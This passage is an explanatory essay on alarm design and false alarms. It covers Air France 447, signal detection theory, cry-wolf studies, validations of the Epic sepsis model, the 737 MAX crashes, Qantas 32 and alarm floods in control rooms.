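| Two bursts of less than a second | The angle passed the trigger, then a false Mach number raised the trigger | A gust or a glitch, now over |
| Continuous for 54 seconds | The highest valid angle is above the trigger | A stall, or another false alarm caused by the speed fault |
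| Silent with measured speeds below 60 knots | There is no valid angle to compare | The stall is over |
| Sounding again after the nose goes down | A valid angle has returned and is far above the trigger | Lowering the nose brought on a stall |

The stall alarm can only be on or off, but the comparison behind it can have three results: danger, no danger and no valid data. The designers used silence for both "no danger" and "no valid data". A pilot can turn to other problems when there is no danger, but has to check for a stall by other means when there is no valid data. A short message such as "stall warning unavailable" would have distinguished the two cases.

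Designers could also keep an alarm sounding until a valid reading shows that the angle has dropped. This would have kept the warning on throughout flight 447's fall, but if valid readings never returned, it would also keep sounding after a successful recovery. The BEA suggested that keeping the stall warning permanently in operation might be beneficial, since severe icing or airborne particles could also corrupt the speed readings. The computers would then need another way to recognise a meaningless vane reading, such as checking whether the aircraft is on the ground.

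The 60-knot rule has become the best-known detail of the accident, but it can't explain why the aircraft stalled, since the stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without effect before the rule first silenced it. The rule did most harm to the captain, who returned to the cockpit just before the continuous warning ended and then heard it start and stop while he tried to work out what was wrong.

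### A fault the computers detected but did not name

The A330 lists failures on a central screen called the ECAM (Electronic Centralized Aircraft Monitor), and Air France and Airbus train crews to read it once the aircraft is under control. On flight 447 it listed consequences of the speed fault, such as the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust and the change to alternate law. It showed no message that the measured speeds were inconsistent, although the check that triggered alternate law is designed to detect several blocked Pitot probes. The messages changed quickly as more urgent ones displaced others. One line showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks may have led the crew to think the main danger was flying too fast.

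People on the ground received better information than the crew did. The aircraft automatically sent fault messages to Air France, and about three hours after the crash a maintenance officer said the problem seemed to be in the Pitot probes. The officer had time to think and knew of similar cases, but the aircraft evidently already had the data needed for the diagnosis. Technicians helping Lufthansa flight 1829 had a similar advantage over its crew.

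Both co-pilots said within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems and set a nose angle and thrust known to keep the aircraft flying safely. A clear message would have given them one cause for what looked like a string of separate failures, and pointed them to that procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but in that exercise the speeds went wrong without any ECAM messages, so it didn't look much like what they faced in flight.

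The flight director also gave misleading guidance. It draws green crossbars on each pilot's main display to show how to steer, and the bars disappear when the computers reject two of the three speed sources. On flight 447 the bars came back automatically whenever two speeds agreed again, unlike the autopilot, which stays off until a pilot presses a button. The bars had been set to hold the cruising altitude, but they returned in a mode that holds a rate of climb, at first 6,000 feet per minute and later 1,400, apparently because the aircraft was climbing at about those rates when they reappeared.

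From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, during almost all of the continuous stall warning, the flight director bars guided the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. The aircraft was soon too slow to climb. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars. The only sign of the new mode was a small text indication, which neither co-pilot read out. Because the bars vanish when the data are bad, a pilot could reasonably take their return as proof that the data were good again and doubt the stall warning.

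### How to announce a degraded mode

Alternate law is a degraded mode, and the ECAM announced it with the words "PROT LOST" ("protections lost"). The announcement succeeded in that the co-pilot in the left seat read it out, but it did not include a warning that the aircraft could now stall. The BEA also points out that the message wasn't quite accurate, because the computers still limited the load on the wings. Alternate law has several versions, some with reduced protections against flying too fast or too slowly, and the ECAM did not show which one was active.

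Flying the aircraft didn't make the change obvious either. In the version of alternate law active on flight 447, the sidestick moved the roll controls directly, so the aircraft rolled in an unfamiliar way, but in pitch it felt nearly the same as before. In a conventional aircraft that is slowing down, the pilot has to pull back more and more to hold height, which is a clue that a stall is near. An A330 in alternate law can slow into a stall without any movement of the stick. The stall speed mark had also vanished from the speed display, because the computers had rejected the speeds they needed to calculate it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may still have believed that the aircraft could not stall, in which case the stall warning would have made no sense to him.

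A useful announcement would state what the crew has lost, what still works and what to do first. For flight 447 it could have read roughly: "Airspeed unreliable. Aircraft can stall. Attitude display valid. Hold pitch and thrust." The attitude display was trustworthy because it uses motion sensors rather than the Pitot probes. The final instruction would probably have helped most. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds after the disconnection with no pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

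The list of what still works is the hardest part to get right, because it can change. A message that the stall warning still worked would have been true at 2:10:05 and false about 100 seconds later, when the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. The computers would have to keep the list up to date without adding to the messages already distracting the crew.

The BEA sets out what designers must provide if they expect a crew to handle a sudden fault:

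- The signs of trouble must be strong enough to break into whatever the crew is doing, and they must be credible.
- The crew must be able to identify the problem very quickly.
- The first actions must be so well practised that they are automatic.
- Nothing else in the cockpit should suggest a different action.

The autopilot alarm got the pilots' attention. But the stall warnings were cut short and hard to believe, the ECAM didn't identify the fault, the crew had not practised the procedure at high altitude, and the flight director indicated a climb.

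### Training, startle and design

The BEA gives the crew's preparation and teamwork as much attention as it gives the cockpit. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, pilots in such exercises typically learned to apply full thrust and raise the nose. But near 38,000 feet, only a descent could have saved the aircraft. The captain had left the cockpit without clearly naming a deputy, though he had implied that it was the pilot flying, who was much less experienced than the other co-pilot. The pilot flying never said what the nose-up inputs were meant to achieve.

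Startle, the brief disruption of thinking and movement that follows a shock, explains the first abrupt pull on the stick fairly well. The BEA admits that it does not as easily explain why the pilot kept pulling. It considers other causes, including a desire to climb out of the cloud and a fear of flying too fast. The pilot later said, "I have the impression we have speed". The display may have added to this fear, because its speed-prediction arrow showed the aircraft accelerating as the probes thawed and the measured speed jumped back up.

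The crew may not have registered the stall warning. The BEA cites research in which people busy with a visual task disregarded rare alarms that conflicted with what they saw. The cockpit was also noisy. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. One pilot pressed a lit amber button, perhaps to stop the noise, but he needed to press the unlit button beside it.

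To find out how unusual the crew's behaviour was, the BEA studied 13 other flights in which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. None of the crews seems to have applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four didn't recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. But all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

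This comparison only partly supports the design explanation. When most crews fail to connect a fault with its procedure, and many dismiss the stall warning, the displays and training are more likely to be at fault than the individual pilots. But crews with the same poor information kept control by holding the aircraft roughly level, so the missing message can't by itself explain flight 447's climb. The sample is small and includes only flights with usable records. The closest parallel is a Brazilian A330 in 2003, whose pilots also made violent nose-up inputs and set off the stall warning several times. They responded by pushing the nose down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

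The aircraft's design also contributed to some of the teamwork problems. On an A330, one pilot can't easily see how the other is moving the sidestick, and at night in cloud, without a visible horizon, the pilots couldn't see the nose rising. The co-pilot in the left seat noticed the climb from the instruments but may never have known how hard the other was pulling back. The BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the speed fault among the factors behind the accident, along with training, surprise and weak task-sharing, and doesn't rank them.

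### The French court rulings

French courts disagreed on whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal decision in 2021 sent it to trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found some acts of imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The Paris appeals court heard the case from September to November 2025 and reversed the acquittals on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

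Much of the judgment concerns information that pilots did not have. In its summary of the companies' faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court criticises Airbus's choice of ECAM display. It holds that if Airbus had introduced a generic message after the first incidents involving all three probes, explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds would have let the crew react properly. It also blames Airbus for being slow to inform airlines about the icing incidents and for not introducing a stall recovery procedure before the accident. It faults Air France for inadequate training and poor use of its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

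The court is more confident than the BEA about what a message would have achieved. The 13 other flights show that crews could survive without a message, but nobody can test whether this crew, already startled and pulling the nose up, would have read one and stopped pulling. The court also cites experts who considered the aircraft recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain returned, whereas the BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then.

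The court also found that Airbus had underestimated the danger of losing airspeed readings by rating it "major" instead of "hazardous", and that this kept EASA from ordering corrective action. The BEA likewise concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about pilots' behaviour on which the "major" rating was based. But it reports that EASA had reviewed the icing incidents itself, confirmed the rating and decided not to require new probes. Airbus and Air France had already chosen to replace the probe model fitted to flight 447, and the first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

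The court rejected the defence's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the accident, and held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" (Dawn, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026). In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus said it would ask the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, to review the legal questions. It noted that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial.

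## False alarms, missed failures and where to set the threshold

In incidents like Air France 447, pilots dismissed brief stall warnings. Airbus could have prevented some of these by making the warning harder to trigger, but then the warning would have come later in a real stall, or not at all. Every alarm designer faces this trade-off. For a rare and dangerous failure, the best design often produces mostly false alarms.

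### Overlapping evidence

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off mathematically. Suppose an alarm measures the vibration of an engine bearing. Failing bearings vibrate more than healthy ones on average, but some healthy bearings vibrate more than some failing ones. A graph of how often each level of vibration occurs would show two overlapping humps, one for healthy bearings and one for failing bearings, and a reading in the overlap could come from either.

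The designer picks a threshold, and the alarm sounds for any reading above it. A lower threshold catches more failures but sets off more false alarms, and a higher one does the opposite. Only a better sensor or better analysis can reduce both errors, by moving the humps for normal and failure readings further apart. Researchers call this separation "sensitivity", or d′ ("d-prime"), and measure it as the number of standard deviations between the two peaks.

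If the humps are bell curves of equal width and d′ is 4.65, an alarm with its threshold halfway between the peaks sounds for 99% of failing bearings (the hit rate) and 1% of healthy ones (the false-alarm rate). If d′ is only 1, the same alarm sounds for 69% of failing bearings and 31% of healthy ones. The designer could still catch 99% of failures by lowering the threshold, but the alarm would then sound for 91% of healthy bearings.

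### When an alert is worth giving

The right threshold also depends on what each kind of error costs. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability, given the evidence, that a failure is real. Sounding the alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Silence is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

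p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a failure exceeds 10%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Now take the alarm with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose that one case in 1,000 is a failure. In 100,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
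|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No failure | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, so the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are real, is about 9%. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but healthy cases are so common that false alarms far outnumber failures.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, sounding the alarm is still clearly right, because the 9% chance of failure is far above the 0.1% limit. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, 100 failures with no alarm would add up to 100,000 units. With the alarm, the single miss adds 1,000 and the false alarms add 999, for a total of 1,999. Moving the threshold in either direction would raise this total. Where the two curves cross, healthy and failing bearings are equally likely to produce the reading, so the chance of failure is still the base rate of 1 in 1,000,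 which is almost exactly the rule's limit.

An operator who handles 1,000 cases should expect about ten false alarms and has a 37% chance of never meeting a real failure. In that case, all of the operator's experience suggests that the alarm is wrong. If operators come to ignore half the alerts, about 50 of the 100 failures go unanswered and the total cost rises from about 2,000 units to about 51,000. So C_FA should include both the time a false alarm wastes and the harm it does to later responses, which a designer can't work out from the equipment alone.

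### What false alarms and misses do to operators

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance with an alarm from reliance on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence means that all is well. An operator of the alarm in the table should double-check its alerts if there is time, but can trust its silence, which is wrong about once in 99,000 cases.

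Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alert is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. In half the trials the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the students had to press a button. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. For a third group, the alert caught every failure but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the last group, the alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with faulty alerts knew which kind of error to expect.

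False alarms reduced compliance, as the theory predicts. Students who had experienced false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds, apparently because they double-checked the gauge after each alert. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds, since every alert they heard was real.

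Students whose aid missed failures did rely on it less. They kept checking the gauge while the aid was silent, and their joystick work suffered. Joystick work also suffered among the students who had false alarms, although their aid never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude the whole system is bad. It's also possible that the extra sounds simply distracted the students.

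The experiment supports the view that false alarms harm an operator's performance more than misses do. This doesn't mean that designers should prefer misses, because a missed failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, where the student could still find it, and overlooking it had no serious consequences. The groups were also tiny, and the aids were much worse than most products.

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized earlier experiments in *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?* and found that below about 70% accuracy, people did worse with an imperfect aid than without it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the limit at around 75% (a d′ of 1.35) and added that people may keep depending on an aid below the limit even when they would do better to ignore it.

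These figures are a useful warning about poor aids, but they don't apply well to rare failures. The alarm in the table is right in 99% of cases, yet 91% of its alerts are false. A broken alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of cases but useless. For rare events, the hit rate and positive predictive value are much more informative than overall reliability.

### The cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory

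Researchers call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Laboratory studies have found it repeatedly, mostly when fewer than half of the alerts are real. Air traffic control offers a way to test for the effect in experienced people whose work has real consequences. Controllers' radar systems produce a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come closer than the rules allow.

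Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They classified 47% of the alerts as false and used changes in aircraft paths to judge whether and when controllers had responded. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

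The last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers watch the aircraft all the time and can judge a conflict for themselves, so the alert is a backup. An operator who can't easily see the underlying evidence has to decide whether to believe the alarm. The alerts were also fairly reliable, with more than half of them true. A comparison across only five facilities could also miss a modest effect. The study is good evidence that false alarms don't always lead operators to ignore alarms, but it didn't test an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten.

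Air traffic control has such alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of minimum-altitude warnings at US en route centres were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it can't show whether controllers were ignoring real alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, which left too few real alerts to measure how well controllers responded to them.

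### Alarms that show how likely a failure is

An ordinary alarm discards much of what the system has measured. In the worked example, the alarm sounds the same whether a reading is just over the threshold, with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a failure, or so high that failure is almost certain. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how likely a failure is, so the operator can tell these cases apart. The warning, caution and advisory levels in a cockpit instead show how urgent a condition is.

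Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988. Participants did a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition, and a simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. The graded likelihood display could help people divide their attention between the tasks and gave them information that they used in their decisions, without necessarily adding to the demands on their attention.

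Suppose the 99% alarm has a second, higher threshold that only 1 in 10,000 healthy cases crosses. If the evidence follows bell curves, 100,000 cases produce about 92 strong alerts, of which 89% are real, and about 1,006 weak alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real. Operators could respond to strong alerts immediately and check weak ones when they had time.

The weak alerts still matter because about 16 of the 100 failures produce one. If operators stopped responding to them, the total cost would rise from about 2,000 units to about 17,500. Later experiments have generally found that people respond more often to strong alerts than to weak ones. That is the purpose of the design, but also its main danger. Wickens and Colcombe called for more research on likelihood alerts. The levels also need to be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the alerts labelled "90% likely" turn out to be real.

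### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have tried a learned alarm for sepsis on a very large scale. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using record-keeping software from Epic Systems. Epic released a model in 2018 that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. It calculates a score every 15 minutes and shows an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

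Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had checked it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) applied it to 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, 7% of all sepsis cases.

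The study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them, and an alert is of little use after a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

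Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

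Two other evaluations ran the new version without showing doctors its scores, so the scores could not influence them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a copy that had not been trained on local data in three hospitals around Boston. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy in nine hospitals of another Massachusetts system.

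| Evaluation | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | New, locally trained | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | New, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | New, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

The new version catches far more sepsis, but most of its alerts are still false, largely because sepsis is uncommon. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC of the four health systems, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, yet 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition was more than three times as common among its patients.

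No single threshold suits every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set it at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At the nine Massachusetts hospitals, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between hits and false alarms, and it flagged 21% of all visits. Responding to such an alert is worthwhile on average if missing a case is at least eight times as bad as responding needlessly. That is surely true when the response is a quick look at the patient, but it might not be when the response is a course of antibiotics. Even at thresholds that few patients ever reached, Dutta and colleagues never found that more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a likelihood alarm built on this score could not have a level that meant "probably sepsis".

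Counting by patient also makes the alerts look more accurate than they do to a nurse or doctor, because the model recalculates its score all day and can raise several alerts for one person. Tuttle and colleagues checked each hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. Only 4% were, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Wong and colleagues similarly found that, with locally trained models, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours.

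Hospitals often reduce the burden of alerts by muting further ones for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and found that muting for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially, although most of those left were false. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, mute the alerts that would have come just before it began. Muting might do less harm with a locally trained model, but a hospital should check this first.

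Staff seem to respond to these alerts as the laboratory experiments would predict. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes the low rate to workload as well as the model's failures.

Even so, sepsis alerts can help patients. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which various kinds of alert system were associated with 19% lower mortality. Hospitals change many things when they start a sepsis programme, so randomised studies are more informative, and their results are mixed. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital sites switched on a septic shock alert in random order.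 The main measure of early treatment was nearly the same in both conditions, at 39.0% and 38.9%.

Another randomised study, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, had a better result. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports that the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and that patients had more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The hospital also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the response didn't depend on one busy doctor believing the alert.

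## When one fault sets off many alarms

In a tightly connected machine, one fault can set off several alerts within seconds, most of them about the fault's consequences. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alerts arrive faster than an operator can read them and act. The sepsis alerts that wear out hospital staff, by contrast, arrive over days and concern many patients. The two 737 MAX accidents show that even a few alerts can overwhelm pilots if they conflict.

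### One false angle on the 737 MAX

On Lion Air flight 610, several systems used the false reading from the left angle-of-attack vane. The table shows what each did with it.

| System | What it did with the false angle | What the crew saw or felt |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | Found the angle high enough for a stall | The captain's control column shook |
| Left air data computer | Used the angle to correct its pressure readings | The captain's speed and altitude read too low |
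| Display comparison | Compared the left and right values | IAS DISAGREE (airspeed) and ALT DISAGREE (altitude) |
| MCAS | Moved the stabiliser to lower the nose | The nose dropped repeatedly and the column became heavy |

The air data computer calculates speed and altitude from air pressure. It needs the angle of the oncoming air because that angle changes the pressure at the side of the fuselage, so a false angle leads to a false correction. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, records that early in the climb the captain's display showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. Later, the "too slow" band on the captain's display touched the "too fast" band, leaving no acceptable speed. The first officer's display, fed by the healthy vane, had no "too slow" band.

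Each of these systems processed the number it received as engineers had intended. The airspeed comparison, for example, checks whether two speeds match. It has no information about how the computers calculated them, so it can only report a speed problem. Tracing the fault to the vane would have required another system that received all the symptoms and worked backwards. The one message that pointed to the vanes, AOA DISAGREE, was not working on these aircraft.

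### Three crews, one kind of fault

The crew that flew the same aircraft the day before the crash survived partly by ignoring most of the alerts. When the stick shaker started, the captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and decided the left-hand ones were wrong. KNKT suspects the captain already knew about earlier speed and altitude faults and the newly replaced vane. The aircraft failed to climb properly three times. The off-duty pilot in the cockpit said it was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold. The captain then switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and left it off.

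This crew went through three checklists, each written for one symptom: unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser. None included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and KNKT reports that the captain continued to Jakarta for that reason. Boeing had records of 27 flights since 2001 on which a 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after takeoff. Only five, including this one, continued to their destination.

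The symptoms then misled the mechanics. The captain reported IAS DISAGREE, ALT DISAGREE and a light for the system that gives the control column its feel, but left out the stick shaker because he believed the airspeed problem had caused it. The engineer in Jakarta followed the repair procedure for ALT DISAGREE and flushed the tubes that carry air pressure to the instruments. According to KNKT, neither that procedure nor the one for IAS DISAGREE included a test of the vane's reading, so completing both would not have revealed the fault.

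On flight 610 the next morning, the captain treated the problem as unreliable airspeed and asked for the memory items, the steps pilots must know by heart, but got no response. A minute and a half later the captain asked again, and the first officer asked what they were. The first officer then could not find the checklist and at one point said there wasn't one. The first officer began reading it aloud 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the captain's first request.

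MCAS works only with the flaps retracted. The crew had stopped it for about two minutes by extending the flaps, apparently without realising it. They retracted the flaps again just as the first officer found the page. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the flaps during the retraction, and no alert linked the flaps to the nose-down trim. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time with the trim switches while the first officer read the checklist and answered the air traffic controller, who kept assigning new headings. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were too short to undo the nose-down trim, and the recordings ended about a minute later.

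The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same set of alerts plus a Master Caution, a general light that directs pilots to look for a fault. After the second nose-down movement they discussed the trim cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs, which were possible only with the electric trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

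The third pilot, who had no controls to hold and no radio calls to answer, probably helped the first crew survive, but three flights are too few to establish this. The crews also differed in what they knew beforehand, and the Ethiopian vane was wrong by almost three times as much.

### The simulator test without the alarms

Boeing had used an engineering simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. The test moved the stabiliser at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

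The NTSB found in 2019 that these tests had left out the stick shaker and the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts. Boeing told investigators that it had wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause, so it never simulated the false angle-of-attack reading that would have triggered them. The safety assessment the NTSB reviewed did not include the alerts either. The test pilots therefore had only the movement to explain, while crews in service also had to make sense of the alerts.

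Testing the movement alone is a reasonable way to find out whether pilots are strong and quick enough to counter it, but it can't show whether they will recognise it. Recognition depends on what else is happening at the time, which depends on what caused the fault.

The other alerts may not fully explain why the three crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The company expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later, which looks less like a runaway. Nobody has separated the effect of this stop-start pattern from that of the alerts, though a simulator study could easily do so.

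The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Several call for manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond promptly and correctly. The last two deal with cockpit design. A-19-15 calls for design standards for diagnostic tools that clarify and prioritize failure indications. A-19-16 asks the FAA to require such tools on large transport aircraft once the standards exist. Boeing's new AOA FAIL message does something like this for one sensor on one type of aircraft, but the NTSB wanted a general standard.

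In 1996, an FAA team wrote that the secondary warnings from a major failure could make it hard for a crew to find the primary one. After Air France 447, French investigators recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning to help crews understand such a situation. The regulator's response was rated "partially adequate" before the file closed in 2019.

### Qantas 32 and a long list of real faults

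On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32 burst a few minutes after takeoff from Singapore. The aircraft was an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board. Fragments of a turbine disc tore through the left wing and cut wiring, fuel lines and hydraulic lines. David Evans, a senior check captain who was in the cockpit, later recalled that the central display showed 43 messages in the first 60 seconds. They covered the engines, hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes and fuel.

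Five pilots were on the flight deck, including two captains there to carry out and supervise a routine check. The aircraft remained controllable, so they could hold near Singapore while they worked through the list. According to the ATSB, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The crew landed safely about an hour and three quarters after the engine burst.

The pilots did not follow every instruction. When messages reported a fuel imbalance between the wings, they decided against the usual remedy of moving fuel across because fuel was leaking and they doubted that the transfer system was intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said he gave up tracking everything that had failed and asked what still worked.

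On the Lion Air flight, one bad number produced many alerts, most of them false. A message naming the root cause would have helped the crew a lot, because they would have known that those alerts were false. On Qantas 32, an A380, one explosion broke many things, so most of the alerts were true. The message "engine 2 has burst" would have explained why so many systems had failed, but the pilots would still have had to find out which brakes worked and how much runway they needed.

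The outcome shows that a crew of five could handle a flood of alarms with time to spare in an aircraft that kept flying. It is sometimes taken as proof that a good crew can do so, but the Lion Air crew had two pilots and about eleven minutes, during which one of them was constantly countering the trim.

### Control rooms and limits on alarm rates

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators did not realise for more than two hours that a stuck valve was letting coolant escape.

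An explosion at a refinery near Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 followed hours of disturbance that began with a lightning storm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds, too fast to read them properly. The plant had graded most of its alarms as high priority, so the grades did little to help the operators choose which to deal with first.

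Such accidents led to guidance on how many alarms one person can handle. The two best-known documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both describe about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191 calls more than 100 in the ten minutes after a major upset excessive, and the rate at Milford Haven was about two and a half times that.

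These limits are rules of thumb, and they suit a refinery better than a cockpit. They cover only the number of alarms, and a crew can be overwhelmed by far fewer than the limits allow. The false angle-of-attack reading on flight 610 produced only a few kinds of alert, but one of them shook the control column continuously, and together they suggested a stall, an instrument fault and a control fault. Counting alarms also doesn't show whether they all call for the same response.

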